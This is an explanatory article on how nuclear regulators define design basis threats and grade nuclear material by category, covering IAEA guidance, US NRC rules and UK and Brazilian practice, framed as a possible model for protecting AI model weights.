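# The design basis threat: how nuclear regulators choose the attackers a facility must withstand, and what that offers the protection of AI model weights

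## What is a design basis threat, and why is the category of the material not enough?

A design basis threat is the official description of the attackers a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. A state or its nuclear regulator writes the description, which covers how many attackers to expect, what they know how to do, what weapons and tools they bring, and whether anyone inside the facility is helping them. The operator then has to arrange its fences, alarms, guards and procedures to stop those attackers.

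Regulators also sort nuclear material into categories by type, enrichment and quantity. The category measures how far the material would take a thief towards a weapon, and so how bad its loss would be. It doesn't indicate who might try to steal the material. A vault that would stop a lone employee may not delay a trained team with explosives. Guards who could stop that team may still never notice an employee stealing material. A site's protection therefore has to depend on both the category and the threat.

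This reasoning isn't specific to uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes guidance on nuclear security, says in *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009) that states can use a design basis threat for any asset with high potential consequences, though its example is other highly radioactive material. AI model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run and alter the model, are also a candidate, though they are very different from radioactive material.

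### The borrowing from reactor safety

The phrase "design basis threat" is modeled on "design basis accident," a term from reactor engineering. No plant can survive every conceivable accident, so safety regulators specify particular ones, and the designer must show that the plant would withstand each of them without endangering the public. A standard example is the sudden and complete rupture of the largest pipe in the cooling system. Such a rupture is unlikely, but specifying it lets an engineer calculate how much emergency water the core would need and how fast, and lets a regulator check the answer.

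A design basis threat describes the attackers a facility must be designed to withstand, just as it must be designed to withstand a burst pipe. The IAEA guide of 2009 defines it as a comprehensive description of the "motivation, intentions and capabilities of potential adversaries" against whom a state and its operators design and evaluate protection. Motivation may be economic, political or ideological. Intentions include getting hold of material, releasing radiation and causing public embarrassment. Capabilities take up most of the list: the number of attackers, how they group and organise, whether insiders collude with them, and their tactics, weapons, explosives, tools, transport, access and skills.

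The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. The NRC says these threats describe in general terms the people who might attempt sabotage or theft, and that its licensees must be able to defend against those people "with high assurance".

The description is useful mainly because the operator who plans a barrier and the official who approves it both use it. Unless they have the same attackers in mind, they will mean different things when they argue about whether the barrier is good enough. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2016), a planning paper for a later edition of the guide, recommends the design basis threat as a common basis for the operator's planning and the authority's approval.

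Officials start from credible intelligence when they write a design basis threat, but the IAEA is explicit that the result is not a statement about actual, prevailing threats. A state can include an armed team without knowing of any such team. It can also leave out attackers its intelligence services worry about, in which case the state itself remains responsible for protection against them.

The comparison with accidents is imperfect because attackers study defences. If they learned exactly which team a site had prepared for, they could bring one more person or a heavier tool. The IAEA therefore advises states to treat the design basis threat as sensitive and restrict access to authorised people, whereas a safety regulator can publish its design basis accidents without making any of them more likely. Attackers also change their methods, so in *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, a short public explanation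 of the tool, the IAEA asks authorities to review the description regularly. It adds that a new threat may call for action before anyone has had time to revise the description.

A state may have several design basis threats, such as one for power reactors and another for shipments, or one for theft and another for sabotage.

### Theft and sabotage

Theft or diversion is the unauthorised removal of nuclear material, by outsiders or insiders. Radiological sabotage is a deliberate act that could endanger the public by releasing radiation, and it need not involve removing anything. The main treaty in this field is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. Its amended text, printed in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), defines sabotage broadly as any deliberate act against a nuclear facility,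 or against nuclear material in use, storage or transport, that could directly or indirectly endanger personnel, the public or the environment through radiation.

These acts make different demands on an attacker. An outside thief has to reach the material, take it and get away with it, while a saboteur only has to reach the right equipment and wreck it. Guards can therefore stop a theft by trapping the thief inside the building, but trapping a saboteur beside the equipment may be too late to prevent the damage.

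Theft and sabotage also differ in their aftermath. Stolen plutonium does its worst harm later and somewhere else, if the thief or a buyer manages to build a weapon, so the authorities have time to pursue it. Sabotage does its harm at the site, and the authorities can only limit it. Under the aims set by the amended Convention, states must have rapid and comprehensive measures to locate and recover missing or stolen material, and must mitigate or minimise the radiological consequences of sabotage.

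### What the categories measure

The international categories grade material for theft. The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, part of the US rules on nuclear exports and imports, reproduces the current table from the IAEA's recommendations. For plutonium and uranium that have not been through a reactor, the thresholds are these:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
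| Plutonium | From 2 kg up | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | From 5 kg up | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | None | From 10 kg up | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above natural but less than 10% | None | None | From 10 kg up |

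The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20% contains 5 kg of it, as does about 5.6 kg enriched to 90%. Enrichment also limits how high a category the material can reach. Fresh fuel enriched to 5% stays in Category III however many tonnes a power plant stores, because a thief would need an industrial plant to enrich it much further before it could be used in a bomb.

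So the table ranks material by how useful it is to a weapon-maker, which can differ sharply from how much harm its release would do to people nearby. Fresh highly enriched uranium reaches Category I at 5 kg of uranium-235, but it is only weakly radioactive, and scattering it would do little harm compared with a release from a damaged power reactor. The reactor typically runs on fuel that was in Category III when it arrived. After months in the core, that fuel is full of fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms, which a saboteur would be trying to release.

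Under the international recommendations, a state may lower the theft grade of fuel that began in Category I or II by one category while the fuel is so radioactive that an unshielded thief would risk a fatal dose within hours. That radioactivity makes the fuel hard to steal but also dangerous if dispersed. A regulator concerned with sabotage therefore has to start from the possible release, which depends on the building, the cooling and the safety equipment as well as on the material.

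### Three kilograms of plutonium

The category of the material is meant to address theft, but even there it leaves much undecided. If a processing plant holds 3 kg of plutonium powder, for example, the material is Category I regardless of who might want to steal it.

The first attacker is an employee who handles the powder and carries out 30 g at a time. The theft takes a hundred trips, and the amount carried on each would by itself count as Category III. Fences and armed guards do little to stop it, since the employee has a badge and walks through the gate every day. Weighing and accounting precise enough to show that a few tens of grams are missing could catch the theft, as could a radiation detector at the exit and a rule that nobody works with the material alone.

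An armed team would take all 3 kg in one visit, and careful accounting the next morning would only confirm a theft the plant already knew about. To stop the team, the plant needs an early alarm, barriers that slow the attackers down, and enough armed responders who can arrive before the attackers leave. An employee who opened a door for the team would weaken some of these defenses, so a design basis threat covers insiders who help outsiders as well as insiders who act alone.

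The threat from employees is real. According to *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, nearly all the known cases in which authorities seized stolen weapons-usable material appear to have originated at plants that process highly enriched uranium or plutonium in bulk. People at these plants regularly handle the material as powder or liquid, which makes it easier for an insider to remove a little undetected. The record covers only recovered material, so it doesn't show how often insiders have succeeded unnoticed, nor does it show how likely an armed raid is. It is still a strong reason to plan for insiders as well as armed outsiders.

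### From consequence to measures

The nuclear method combines the category and the threat in four steps. The first is to identify the consequence, which in the example is the loss of 3 kg of plutonium, enough for Category I. The second is to identify the attackers, as defined in the state's design basis threat for such a plant. The third is to set the performance required against them, such as detecting the team and delaying it until armed officers arrive. The last is to choose the measures, such as walls, sensors and the number of guards on each shift.

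Regulators need to define the threat before they set barrier requirements, because how long a barrier delays an intruder depends on what the intruder is carrying. A steel door may hold for a long time against hand tools but only for seconds against explosives. A requirement that barriers delay an intruder for ten minutes is therefore meaningless until someone specifies the intruder's equipment, and even the highest category of material doesn't specify it.

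A regulator can spare the operator some of these links. In one approach the IAEA describes, authorities write prescriptive requirements, and operators follow them instead of designing their own defences against a stated attacker. Such requirements can even be based on the category alone. For example, an annex to the Convention sets levels of protection for international transport according to the category of the shipment. Prescriptive requirements are simpler to write and to inspect. But whoever decides how thick a wall must be has some attacker in mind, and if that attacker isn't written down, others can't easily tell when the wall is no longer thick enough.

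How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of an attack could be. The IAEA argued in 2009 that more serious consequences make it more important to be confident that protection will work as planned, and that the highest confidence requires a close match between the measures and the threat. For material that could cause less harm, a state can use a representative threat statement, a less detailed description of attackers from which the regulator writes its requirements. The planning paper of 2016 gave Category II material and radioactive sources as examples where a full design basis threat might not be required or feasible. The current guide, the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* of 2021, covers both kinds of document.

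### What the IAEA and the Convention ask of states

The categories are older than the design basis threat in the international recommendations. The IAEA first published those recommendations in 1975 as an information circular, INFCIRC/225, and has revised them five times. The second revision, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1989), already had a chapter on assigning nuclear activities to protection categories. The design basis threat first appeared in revision 4, in 1999, according to the IAEA planning paper. That was twenty years after the first American rule.

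Revision 5, the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), remains in use. ICTP (2026), a physics research centre in Trieste, included it in the timetable of its April 2026 nuclear security school with the IAEA. Revision 5 recommends that states base their security requirements on a threat assessment or a design basis threat. It also recommends that they protect the computers used for physical protection, nuclear safety and material accounting against compromise, in line with the threat they have assessed. Revision 4 covered the secrecy of sensitive information but not computer attacks.

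None of this guidance binds states by itself. It becomes legally binding under some bilateral agreements, in which the supplier of nuclear material requires the recipient to apply INFCIRC/225.

The Convention does bind its parties. As adopted in 1979, it required protection for nuclear material in international transport. The 2005 amendment extended the requirements to material in domestic use and storage and to nuclear facilities, but not to military material. The amendment entered into force for Canada on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2016).

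Each party must now maintain a system of physical protection, supported by laws and a competent authority, and must apply twelve Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Under one principle, protection should be based on the state's current evaluation of the threat. Another, the graded approach, requires states to consider that evaluation, the attractiveness and nature of the material, and the possible consequences of theft and sabotage. A state that looked only at the category table would leave out most of these factors. The principles also give nuclear licence holders the prime responsibility for carrying out protection, while the state is entirely responsible for the system as a whole.

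The phrase "design basis threat" does not appear in these principles. Parties to the Convention must have a current evaluation of the threat, but the treaty leaves each party to translate that evaluation into a specific set of attackers, defined by their numbers, skills and equipment, that an operator can be told to defeat.

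## How does a state decide which attackers to include?

The IAEA's 2021 guide divides the choice of attackers into two stages. National authorities first write a threat assessment, which records what they believe about everyone who might credibly attack nuclear material or facilities in the country. They then narrow this down to the attackers they have decided to plan for, group them, and adjust the result until they have a threat statement that a regulator can use.

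### Who takes part, and what they collect

The government first decides who is responsible for what. One body can lead the whole process, or one can run the assessment and another write the statement. In 2009 the IAEA preferred that the body overseeing nuclear security lead the whole process, because it understands the protection that the statement will shape. Its 2021 guide allows either arrangement as long as the roles are clear.

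No single agency has all the necessary knowledge. Intelligence officers know about armed groups but may never have been inside a fuel plant, and nuclear regulators, who know the plants, have little practice in judging intelligence. The decision therefore involves intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, the interior and foreign ministries, computer security centres and the regulator.

Operators also contribute by reporting local threats and past incidents, and they know what a new requirement would cost and whether it would interfere with safety. The lead authority makes the final decision, though the industry's influence on it has caused a dispute in the United States.

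The IAEA advises against relying on a single source of information. Besides secret intelligence, officials can use reports from customs, Interpol and shipping companies, international incident databases, commercial computer security firms and the press. Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, so officials can also study attacks on other critical infrastructure. The IAEA also tells them to consider credible abilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, attackers who work in stages over long periods, and tampering with hardware or software before a supplier delivers it.

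Officials then judge how credible each report is, based on whether the source is trustworthy and has enough technical expertise. An honest informant who can't recognize plutonium may still be wrong. The agencies should say how confident they are in the information they supply, and they collect more where there are gaps.

### What officials record about each attacker

The IAEA lists twenty attributes for officials to consider, but accepts that they won't have data on all of them for every attacker. The table groups the main attributes and gives an example of how each can affect a site's protection.

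| Attribute | What officials record | How it can affect protection |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Political, financial, ideological or personal reasons; persistence; willingness to die | Attackers who expect to die don't need an escape route |
| Intention | Sabotage, theft of material, theft of sensitive information | Which rooms, equipment and records need protection |
| Numbers | Attackers, coordinators and supporters | How many armed responders the site needs |
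| Weapons and explosives | Types and quantities, bought or improvised | What guards and walls must withstand |
| Tools | Mechanical, thermal, electronic and communications equipment | How long a barrier will delay an intruder |
| Transport | Land, sea or air; types and numbers of vehicles | Where attackers can arrive and how much they can carry |
| Knowledge and skills | Site layout, security plans, engineering, military experience, ability to stage a diversion | How quickly attackers can find and reach the target |
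| Computer skills | Knowledge of control systems, reverse engineering, hiding the origin of an attack | Which alarms and records might fail or mislead the guards |
| Insider help | How many insiders, whether active or passive, violent or non-violent | Which tasks nobody should do alone |

The assessment describes only the attackers. Operators or regulators work out specific attack scenarios once they know which attackers the statement includes.

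Officials have good reason to assess capability and intention separately, because intention is usually harder to observe and can change much faster. A group may need years to acquire weapons and training, and may leave traces while doing so, but its leaders can pick a new target in an afternoon. In a single combined score, a well-armed group with no known interest in nuclear sites might rank the same as a hostile loner with no means of attack, even though the group could become dangerous much sooner.

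The IAEA therefore allows officials to drop an attacker who lacks the necessary capability, but advises more care before dropping a highly capable one who merely seems to lack a motive. Officials should first ask how good their information is and whether the attacker's known aims are consistent with the harm in question.

### From a list to a requirement

The lead authority turns the assessment into a design basis threat by screening the attackers, grouping those who remain, adjusting the descriptions for policy reasons, tailoring them to particular sites and finalizing the text.

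To screen attackers, officials first identify the targets where an attack could have unacceptable consequences, then ask which attackers are capable of causing them. They must ignore the protection already in place. Otherwise they would exclude an attacker whom the existing fence would stop, the statement would no longer give any reason to have the fence, and the operator could take it down. Officials should also record why they excluded each attacker and reconsider if new information undermines the reason.

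The 2021 wording of the test refers to unacceptable *radiological* consequences, which fits sabotage better than theft. The IAEA's 2009 wording referred to unacceptable consequences of any kind. But the current guide also recommends considering a design basis threat for the theft of Category I material, so a state should presumably count the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium as unacceptable too.

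Officials next sort the remaining attackers into types. They may use labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals", but the recorded attributes define each type. Each type has to combine attributes that could realistically occur together, so the IAEA warns against simply collecting the worst attribute of every attacker.

After the policy adjustments, the authority tailors the threat description. A plant's location, design and working practices can change what an attacker might do there, and a shipment needs a description that accounts for its route. The authority then invites comments from other agencies and affected parties before it decides on the text.

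### Cost, caution and the limit of the operator's duty

Policy can raise or lower the assumed capabilities. Caution tends to raise them, because officials may want to allow for poor data, keep the protection effective as attackers improve, or include a type of attacker about whom they have little intelligence. Public confidence and the worries of neighbouring countries can also raise them. For a new plant, the IAEA suggests that a state may design against stronger attackers than the current assessment indicates, because adding protection after the plant opens could cost more.

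Cost can lead a state to require protection against less capable attackers. Officials weigh what a facility contributes to society against the harm an attack could do and the cost of preventing it. They may also compare that cost with what the country spends on protecting chemicals, explosives or biological agents that could do similar harm. Neither guide offers a formula for this. In 2009 the IAEA defined risk as a combination of how severe the consequences of an attack would be and how likely it was to succeed, and let the authorities decide how much risk was acceptable.

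The 2009 guide cautioned that concern about costs should not lead officials to understate the threat, although costs could influence whether the state or the operator dealt with it. The 2021 guide has no equivalent sentence, and it accepts that cost–benefit considerations might reduce the capabilities attackers are assumed to have. The omission matters because someone who sees only the final statement can't tell whether officials thought stronger attackers were unlikely or too expensive to stop. The 2021 guide asks officials to document why they screen out an attacker, but it doesn't ask them to document the reasons for policy adjustments.

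Policy also determines where the operator's responsibility ends. Under the 2021 guide, the state sets a level of attacker capability above which it takes the main responsibility, because an operator may not have the means to respond. The design basis threat has to stay below that level. Officials can therefore exclude an attacker for being too strong, even if an attack is quite plausible. The state must cover these attackers in its own contingency plan, coordinated with the operator's, and the operator may still have to help. The exact duties depend on national law.

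In 2009 the IAEA drew a second, higher line. The state had the main responsibility for attackers between the two lines. Nobody would set aside resources specifically for attackers above the higher line, and the country would rely on whatever protection it happened to have. The 2021 guide drops the higher line, which makes the scheme simpler but less explicit about the attackers for whom a government has no real plan.

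### An invented example

Suppose that the plant described earlier, with its 3 kg of plutonium powder, is in a country whose threat assessment lists four candidates:

- A protest group has blocked the plant's gate several times and once climbed the outer fence.
- A criminal gang robs cash depots with explosives and cutting tools, and usually pays someone inside for information.
- An extremist movement across the border has automatic weapons and members who are willing to die. It has attacked government buildings with dozens of fighters.
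- A disgruntled technician handles the powder at work. Officials based this description on a theft at a plant abroad.

Officials screen out the protest group because it cannot remove the plutonium or cause a serious release. They would reach the same conclusion even if the plant had no fence. If the group later recruited people with the skills to do either, officials would have to reassess it. Meanwhile, the police can deal with the blockades.

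The gang has never shown any interest in plutonium, but officials keep it on the list because it steals for profit and might find a buyer. They also keep the extremists, who have both the means and the motive, and the technician, whose access makes up for the lack of weapons.

They then merge the gang and the extremists into one type, an armed outside team. A movement with money could hire or train people to use explosives and cutting tools, so the team could realistically have those skills as well as automatic weapons and a willingness to die. Dozens of fighters couldn't realistically arrive unnoticed as the gang could, so the merged team is small, and the army takes responsibility for a larger force. The technician remains a separate type, though the armed team may have an insider's help.

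Policy changes the description further. Reports about the gang are thin, so officials cautiously assume that the team can split up and stage a diversion. They also consider giving it an armoured vehicle, but the operator points out that stopping one would mean rebuilding the outer wall. Officials assign that threat to the army and record that cost was the reason. Finally, because the plant stands beside a river, they add boats. The resulting statement looks like this:

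| | Armed outside team | Insider acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Theft or sabotage | Theft, all at once or in small amounts |
| Number | A small team that can split into two groups | One |
| Willing to die | Yes | No |
| Weapons and explosives | Automatic weapons and breaching explosives | None |
| Tools | Hand and power tools | Whatever is available at work |
| Transport | Road vehicles and boats | The usual journey to work |
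| Knowledge | Site layout and working hours | Handling procedures and accounting rules |
| Computer skills | Can use purchased software to disrupt communications | Has an ordinary user's access to material records |
| Insider help | One non-violent employee | None |

A real statement would give exact figures instead of "small". The IAEA's model is a similar table, with columns for armed and unarmed attackers, but it leaves the values blank for each state to fill in. Neither the gang nor the movement is recognisable in the finished example, so the operator learns what to defend against without learning which groups the intelligence agencies are watching.

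### When a less detailed statement will do

The IAEA advises states to consider a full design basis threat for the theft of Category I material, for sabotage that could have high radiological consequences, and for any other case where the consequences would be severe. Where the consequences would be smaller, a state should still consider one if it knows that someone intends to attack, if it has found a highly capable attacker whose intentions are unknown, or if its threat assessment is too uncertain. When the assessment is uncertain, a design basis threat can give greater assurance that the protection is sufficient.

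Otherwise a representative threat statement may be enough. Officials follow much the same process, usually with less rigour and perhaps with fewer agencies, and they don't tailor the result to particular sites. Operators then follow the regulator's rules without seeing the threat information. This approach can suit a large class of similar facilities, such as irradiators that use strong radioactive sources.

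A design basis threat takes more work than fixed rules. The operator has to develop attack scenarios and design its own protection, the regulator has to judge whether the design works, and both need skilled staff. A shortage of such staff may influence a state's choice of approach, but the IAEA says that a state that needs the extra assurance should provide the resources. States can also combine the two, using performance requirements for some threats and fixed rules for others.

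### What triggers a review

The IAEA gives every 12 to 18 months as an example of how often to review the assessment and the statements. Some events may call for a review sooner:

- an attack or other event, at home or abroad, that significantly changes the threat, even if it has nothing to do with nuclear material
- a change in law, policy or international arrangements that shifts responsibilities
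- a change at a facility, such as the use of more highly enriched uranium
- a proposal from an operator, a competent authority or a technical support organisation.

A review may find that nothing needs to change, but any change to the statement means more work for each site. A guide from the Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, calls for a new vulnerability assessment whenever the design basis threat assessment changes.

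When a threat develops too quickly for a full review, the IAEA wants authorities to be able to warn operators directly. It also suggests that states define raised threat levels in advance, each with its own extra security measures, so that operators already know what to do when the level goes up.

### What changed after 2009

Computer security was the main reason for replacing the 2009 guide, which covered it with a single entry for "cyber" skills in its list of attributes. According to the IAEA's 2016 planning paper, that entry gave states little help in describing the threat to the computers they should protect under Revision 5.

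The 2021 model table has a section on computer attacks. Officials record whether attackers use standard software, malware or tools of their own, and whether they can interfere with the supply chain or keep attacking over a long period. The section also covers insiders with access to computer systems, including administrators and outside vendors. The IAEA also describes "blended" attacks, such as an armed intrusion by people carrying electronically falsified credentials. It considers a cyber-attack alone "very unlikely to be sufficient" for removing nuclear material, but such an attack could disable the alarms or corrupt the records that would expose a theft.

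Other additions in the new edition include attacks from a distance with drones, missiles or directed energy weapons. At a workshop in 2014, countries had said they found the alternatives to a design basis threat confusing, so the IAEA introduced the term "representative threat statement" in the new edition. They had also wanted more help with threat descriptions for particular facilities or shipments, which the tailoring step provides.

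According to the IAEA's planning paper, experts had concluded that the basic method still applied in principle to all credible threats and that computer threats only needed more detail. That may be too optimistic about timing, because a newly discovered software flaw can give many attackers a way in overnight, while a group's supply of rifles usually changes slowly. For computer attacks, a state probably has to rely more on the urgent warnings than on the regular review.

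### Practice in the United Kingdom and Brazil

In the United Kingdom, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero produces the design basis threat, according to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent regulator that assesses operators' security plans. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes its approach as "outcome focussed", meaning that ONR defines what security must achieve and lets operators choose and justify the measures. ONR introduced this approach in 2017 and said that improvements in operators' own security management had made it possible. That fits the IAEA's view that a performance-based system needs competent operators.

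Britain has also used separate documents for physical and computer threats. A security report for the UK HPR1000 (2020), a Chinese reactor design proposed for Britain, lists planning assumptions about malicious capabilities alongside a "Cyber Design Basis Threat". Because the designers had to plan the reactor's protection before they had a specific site, they used the national threat as a baseline. The UK HPR1000 documents leave matters such as local geography to the future licensee's site security plan.

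In Brazil, operators originally estimated the threat to their own facilities without common criteria, while the regulator prescribed the protective measures, according to *The Impact of Implementing the Design Basis Threat Concept* (Garcêz, Lima and colleagues, 2025). Britain does almost the reverse, setting the threat centrally and letting operators choose the measures. Under the Brazilian arrangement, an operator can save money by choosing weak attackers. Garcêz, Lima and colleagues, most of whom work for Brazil's regulator, warn that this arrangement can lead to too little protection. They add that the fixed rules treated high-risk and medium-risk facilities alike.

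Under the plan that Garcêz and colleagues describe, the intelligence agencies would write a National Threat Report, and the state would define the threat for the most important facilities. The agencies involved would first agree on a joint plan and a list of critical facilities. They would then identify the threats, prepare attack scenarios and performance requirements, and set up regular reviews. The regulator has coordinated this work since 2018, but Garcêz and colleagues still described much of it as a proposal in 2025.

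Their case for the change is based on a review of documents, which shows that the old rules had gaps but not how much safer the new ones would make any facility. They also find that the reform would have no economic impact on the state or operators. That is hard to believe, because the IAEA expects a design basis threat to require more resources from both, and strengthening inadequate protection costs money.

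### Should the details be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the exact number of attackers and their weapons and tools, because an attacker who knew these details could plan to exceed them. Disclosing the document could also reveal intelligence sources. In 2009 the IAEA said people with access would usually need official authorisation and secure storage.

But the IAEA acknowledged that operators, police and other responders need to read at least part of the statement, and it suggested a less sensitive version for organisations that don't normally handle classified information. The public has an interest in it too, because officials decide on the public's behalf how much risk to accept and which attackers the state will deal with at its own expense.

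Britain tells outsiders little about the threats its nuclear facilities must withstand. When the MP Llew Smith asked about the design basis threat in June 2002, the minister replied that the assessment was classified and that he could publish no further details. His reply in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary debates, added only that the Director of Civil Nuclear Security assured himself that each operator's protection was adequate and tested, so Parliament had to rely on the director's judgment. ONR still withholds the annexes to its assessment principles, including its tables for categorising material for theft, although the IAEA publishes the international thresholds.

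The United States publishes more. Anyone can read the general description in its regulations, although most of the analysis behind it is not public, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment* page. Citizens can therefore at least argue about the kinds of attackers the rules cover, without attackers getting the detailed specification.

Governments have much less reason to hide how they reached their decision than what they decided. An attacker gains little from knowing which ministries took part or when they last reviewed the document. Publishing how far cost had lowered the assumed number of attackers would reveal more, but legislators or auditors with security clearance could check that in private. Without such a check, the only people able to notice that the threat was set too low could be those who set it.

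## What does the category decide, and what does the threat decide?

At an American fuel plant, the category of the material determines whether the operator must defeat specified thieves, and the design basis threat determines how capable those thieves are. Nuclear power plants mostly hold low-category material, but their operators must still defeat specified attackers because sabotage could release large amounts of radiation.

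The NRC's general rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, requires each licensee to protect its site against sabotage, theft, or both. The more detailed rules for each type of facility determine which.

### Two threats in nearly the same words

The NRC defines its two design basis threats in section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. One covers radiological sabotage, and the other covers the theft or diversion of "formula quantities" of strategic special nuclear material. This material is plutonium, uranium-233, or the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more.

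A formula quantity is the American version of Category I. The definitions in the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations give the formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

For a single material, this gives the usual thresholds of 5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium. It also covers mixtures. A plant with 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1 kg of plutonium has a total of 3,000 + 2,500 = 5,500, which puts it in Category I even though each material alone would be in Category II.

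The table compares the two threats as they stood in July 2026. Much of the wording dates from a revision in 2007.

| | Sabotage threat | Theft threat |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Violent assault, stealth or deception, including diversions | Same |
| Grouping | One group at one entry point, several groups at several points, groups with individuals, or individuals at separate points | Same |
| People | Dedicated, with military training and skills, willing to kill or die, and able to identify the right equipment or location | Same |
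| Inside help | Knowledgeable; active, passive or both | Same |
| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy | Same |
| Carried equipment | Incapacitating agents and explosives | Same |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles that bring people and equipment close to vital areas | Land and water vehicles that carry people and equipment |
| Other threats | An internal threat, a land vehicle bomb, a waterborne bomb and a cyber attack | Same |
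| Who must defeat it | Power reactors and Category I fuel facilities | Category I fuel facilities |
| What some other licensees may leave out | The vehicles and both kinds of bomb | Both kinds of bomb |

The only real difference between the two descriptions is the vehicles. A saboteur's vehicle has to get near the vital areas, the parts of a plant with equipment that prevents a radioactive release. The theft description doesn't require this, because a thief may be heading for a storeroom instead.

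The public text describes the armed team in detail but only mentions the internal threat and the cyber attack, without specifying skills, access or tools. It also omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that announced the revised rule, explains that the commission keeps details such as specific weapons and ammunition in separate "adversary characteristics documents". Only people with clearance and a need to know can read them. The NRC can change these documents without changing the regulation, provided the new details still fit the regulation's wording.

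Two nearly identical descriptions can therefore stand for attackers of very different strength. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had seen the classified versions when it published *Nuclear Security* (2007). It reported that the NRC had a more rigorous design basis threat for licensees with Category I material than for commercial power plants, a difference nobody could learn from section 73.1.

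### Which licensees can leave parts out

Category I fuel facilities have to defeat both sets of attackers in full. There are very few of these facilities; a letter from the NRC (2007) to a member of Congress referred to "both" of them.

Some other licensees don't have to plan for every item in the list. They include non-power reactors, such as research reactors, which have separate security requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations. These licensees can leave out vehicle bombs and waterborne bombs under both threats, and land and water vehicles under the sabotage threat only. The NRC's text includes no reason for the difference, but a thief who has to get away with heavy material is perhaps more likely than a saboteur to need a vehicle.

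Under a further exemption, operators who store spent fuel under the general licence that comes with a power reactor licence don't have to protect against a waterborne bomb.

### The category as a switch

A fuel plant must be able to defeat the theft threat only if it holds Category I material. An operator with only Category II or Category III material follows a list of measures in section 73.67 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Licensee fixed site and in-transit requirements for the physical protection*, and doesn't have to defeat any specified team of attackers. American rules describe the strategic significance of Category II material as "moderate" and that of Category III material as "low".

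With Category II material, the operator must:

- use and store the material in a lit area with controlled access, and monitor the area with an alarm or by other means
- screen people before they get unescorted access, issue badges, and escort visitors at all times
- search vehicles and packages at random as they leave
- have at least one watchman on each shift, able to contact a response force
- write down what to do if someone steals the material or threatens to.

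The Category III list is shorter. The operator keeps the material in a controlled area, monitors it, makes sure a watchman or an off-site force will respond to an intrusion, and has written procedures for a theft.

The NRC wants these measures to make theft less likely and to help the authorities find missing material. The operator has to detect intruders and the removal of material early, and call for help. The section mentions an "external adversary" but doesn't specify that adversary's numbers, skills or equipment. An inspector can therefore check that the alarm works and the watchman is on duty, but has no specified attacker to use in judging whether these measures are enough.

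This is a sensible way to protect material that a thief couldn't use straight away. If the thief needs to steal more of it, or to enrich it further, the authorities have time to get it back. An operator with Category I material can't count on that time, so it has to prevent the theft.

The result also depends on how the NRC counts the material. If an operator divides a Category II quantity among several buildings, it can use the Category III measures in any building that holds only a Category III quantity. The NRC is stricter about transport. It can order a shipper to wait if two Category II shipments containing plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium might be on the road at the same time and would together make a formula quantity. The switch therefore involves some judgement about attackers. The NRC allows for a thief who might rob two shipments, but seems less worried about one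 who might rob two buildings on the same site, where the total is still no more than Category II.

### Why the switch doesn't decide what a power reactor needs

An ordinary nuclear power plant would need very little security if the category decided everything. Its fresh fuel is in Category III, so an alarm, someone to respond to it and written procedures would cover most of the requirements.

Even those theft rules for the lower categories can stop applying once the fuel has been in the reactor. Section 73.67 exempts material that is hard to separate from other radioactive substances and gives off more than 1 gray per hour at one metre. Fuel in this state is also the most dangerous to the public if a saboteur releases it.

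The sabotage threat covers the gap. It applies to a power reactor because of what an attack on the plant could do, whatever the category of its fuel. As long as a reactor operator protects the plant's protected area under the reactor security rules, it also doesn't have to follow the separate lists in section 73.67 for material inside that area. The NRC evidently expects the guards and barriers that stop saboteurs to be enough for Category II or III fuel as well.

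That is a reasonable assumption for fuel enriched to 5%, which few thieves could use. It is less certain for a reactor with more highly enriched fuel, because a plan to defend the cooling equipment may not defend a fuel store elsewhere in the protected area well.

### One hundred kilograms on either side of the line

Suppose a fuel plant holds 100 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75%, which contains 19.75 kg of uranium-235. Because the enrichment is below 20%, the material is in Category II, and the plant follows the list.

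If the same 100 kg were enriched to 20%, it would contain 20 kg of uranium-235, only 250 g more. But it would be in Category I, with four times the threshold quantity, and the operator would have to be able to defeat a team with military training, automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. The table adds other quantities for comparison.

| Uranium at a fuel plant | Enrichment | Uranium-235 | Category | What the operator must do about theft |
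|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 kg | 5% | 1,000 kg | III | Follow the shorter list |
| 50 kg | 19.75% | 9.875 kg | III | Follow the shorter list |
| 100 kg | 19.75% | 19.75 kg | II | Follow the longer list |
| 1,000 kg | 19.75% | 197.5 kg | II | Follow the longer list |
| 25 kg | 20% | 5 kg | I | Defeat the theft threat |
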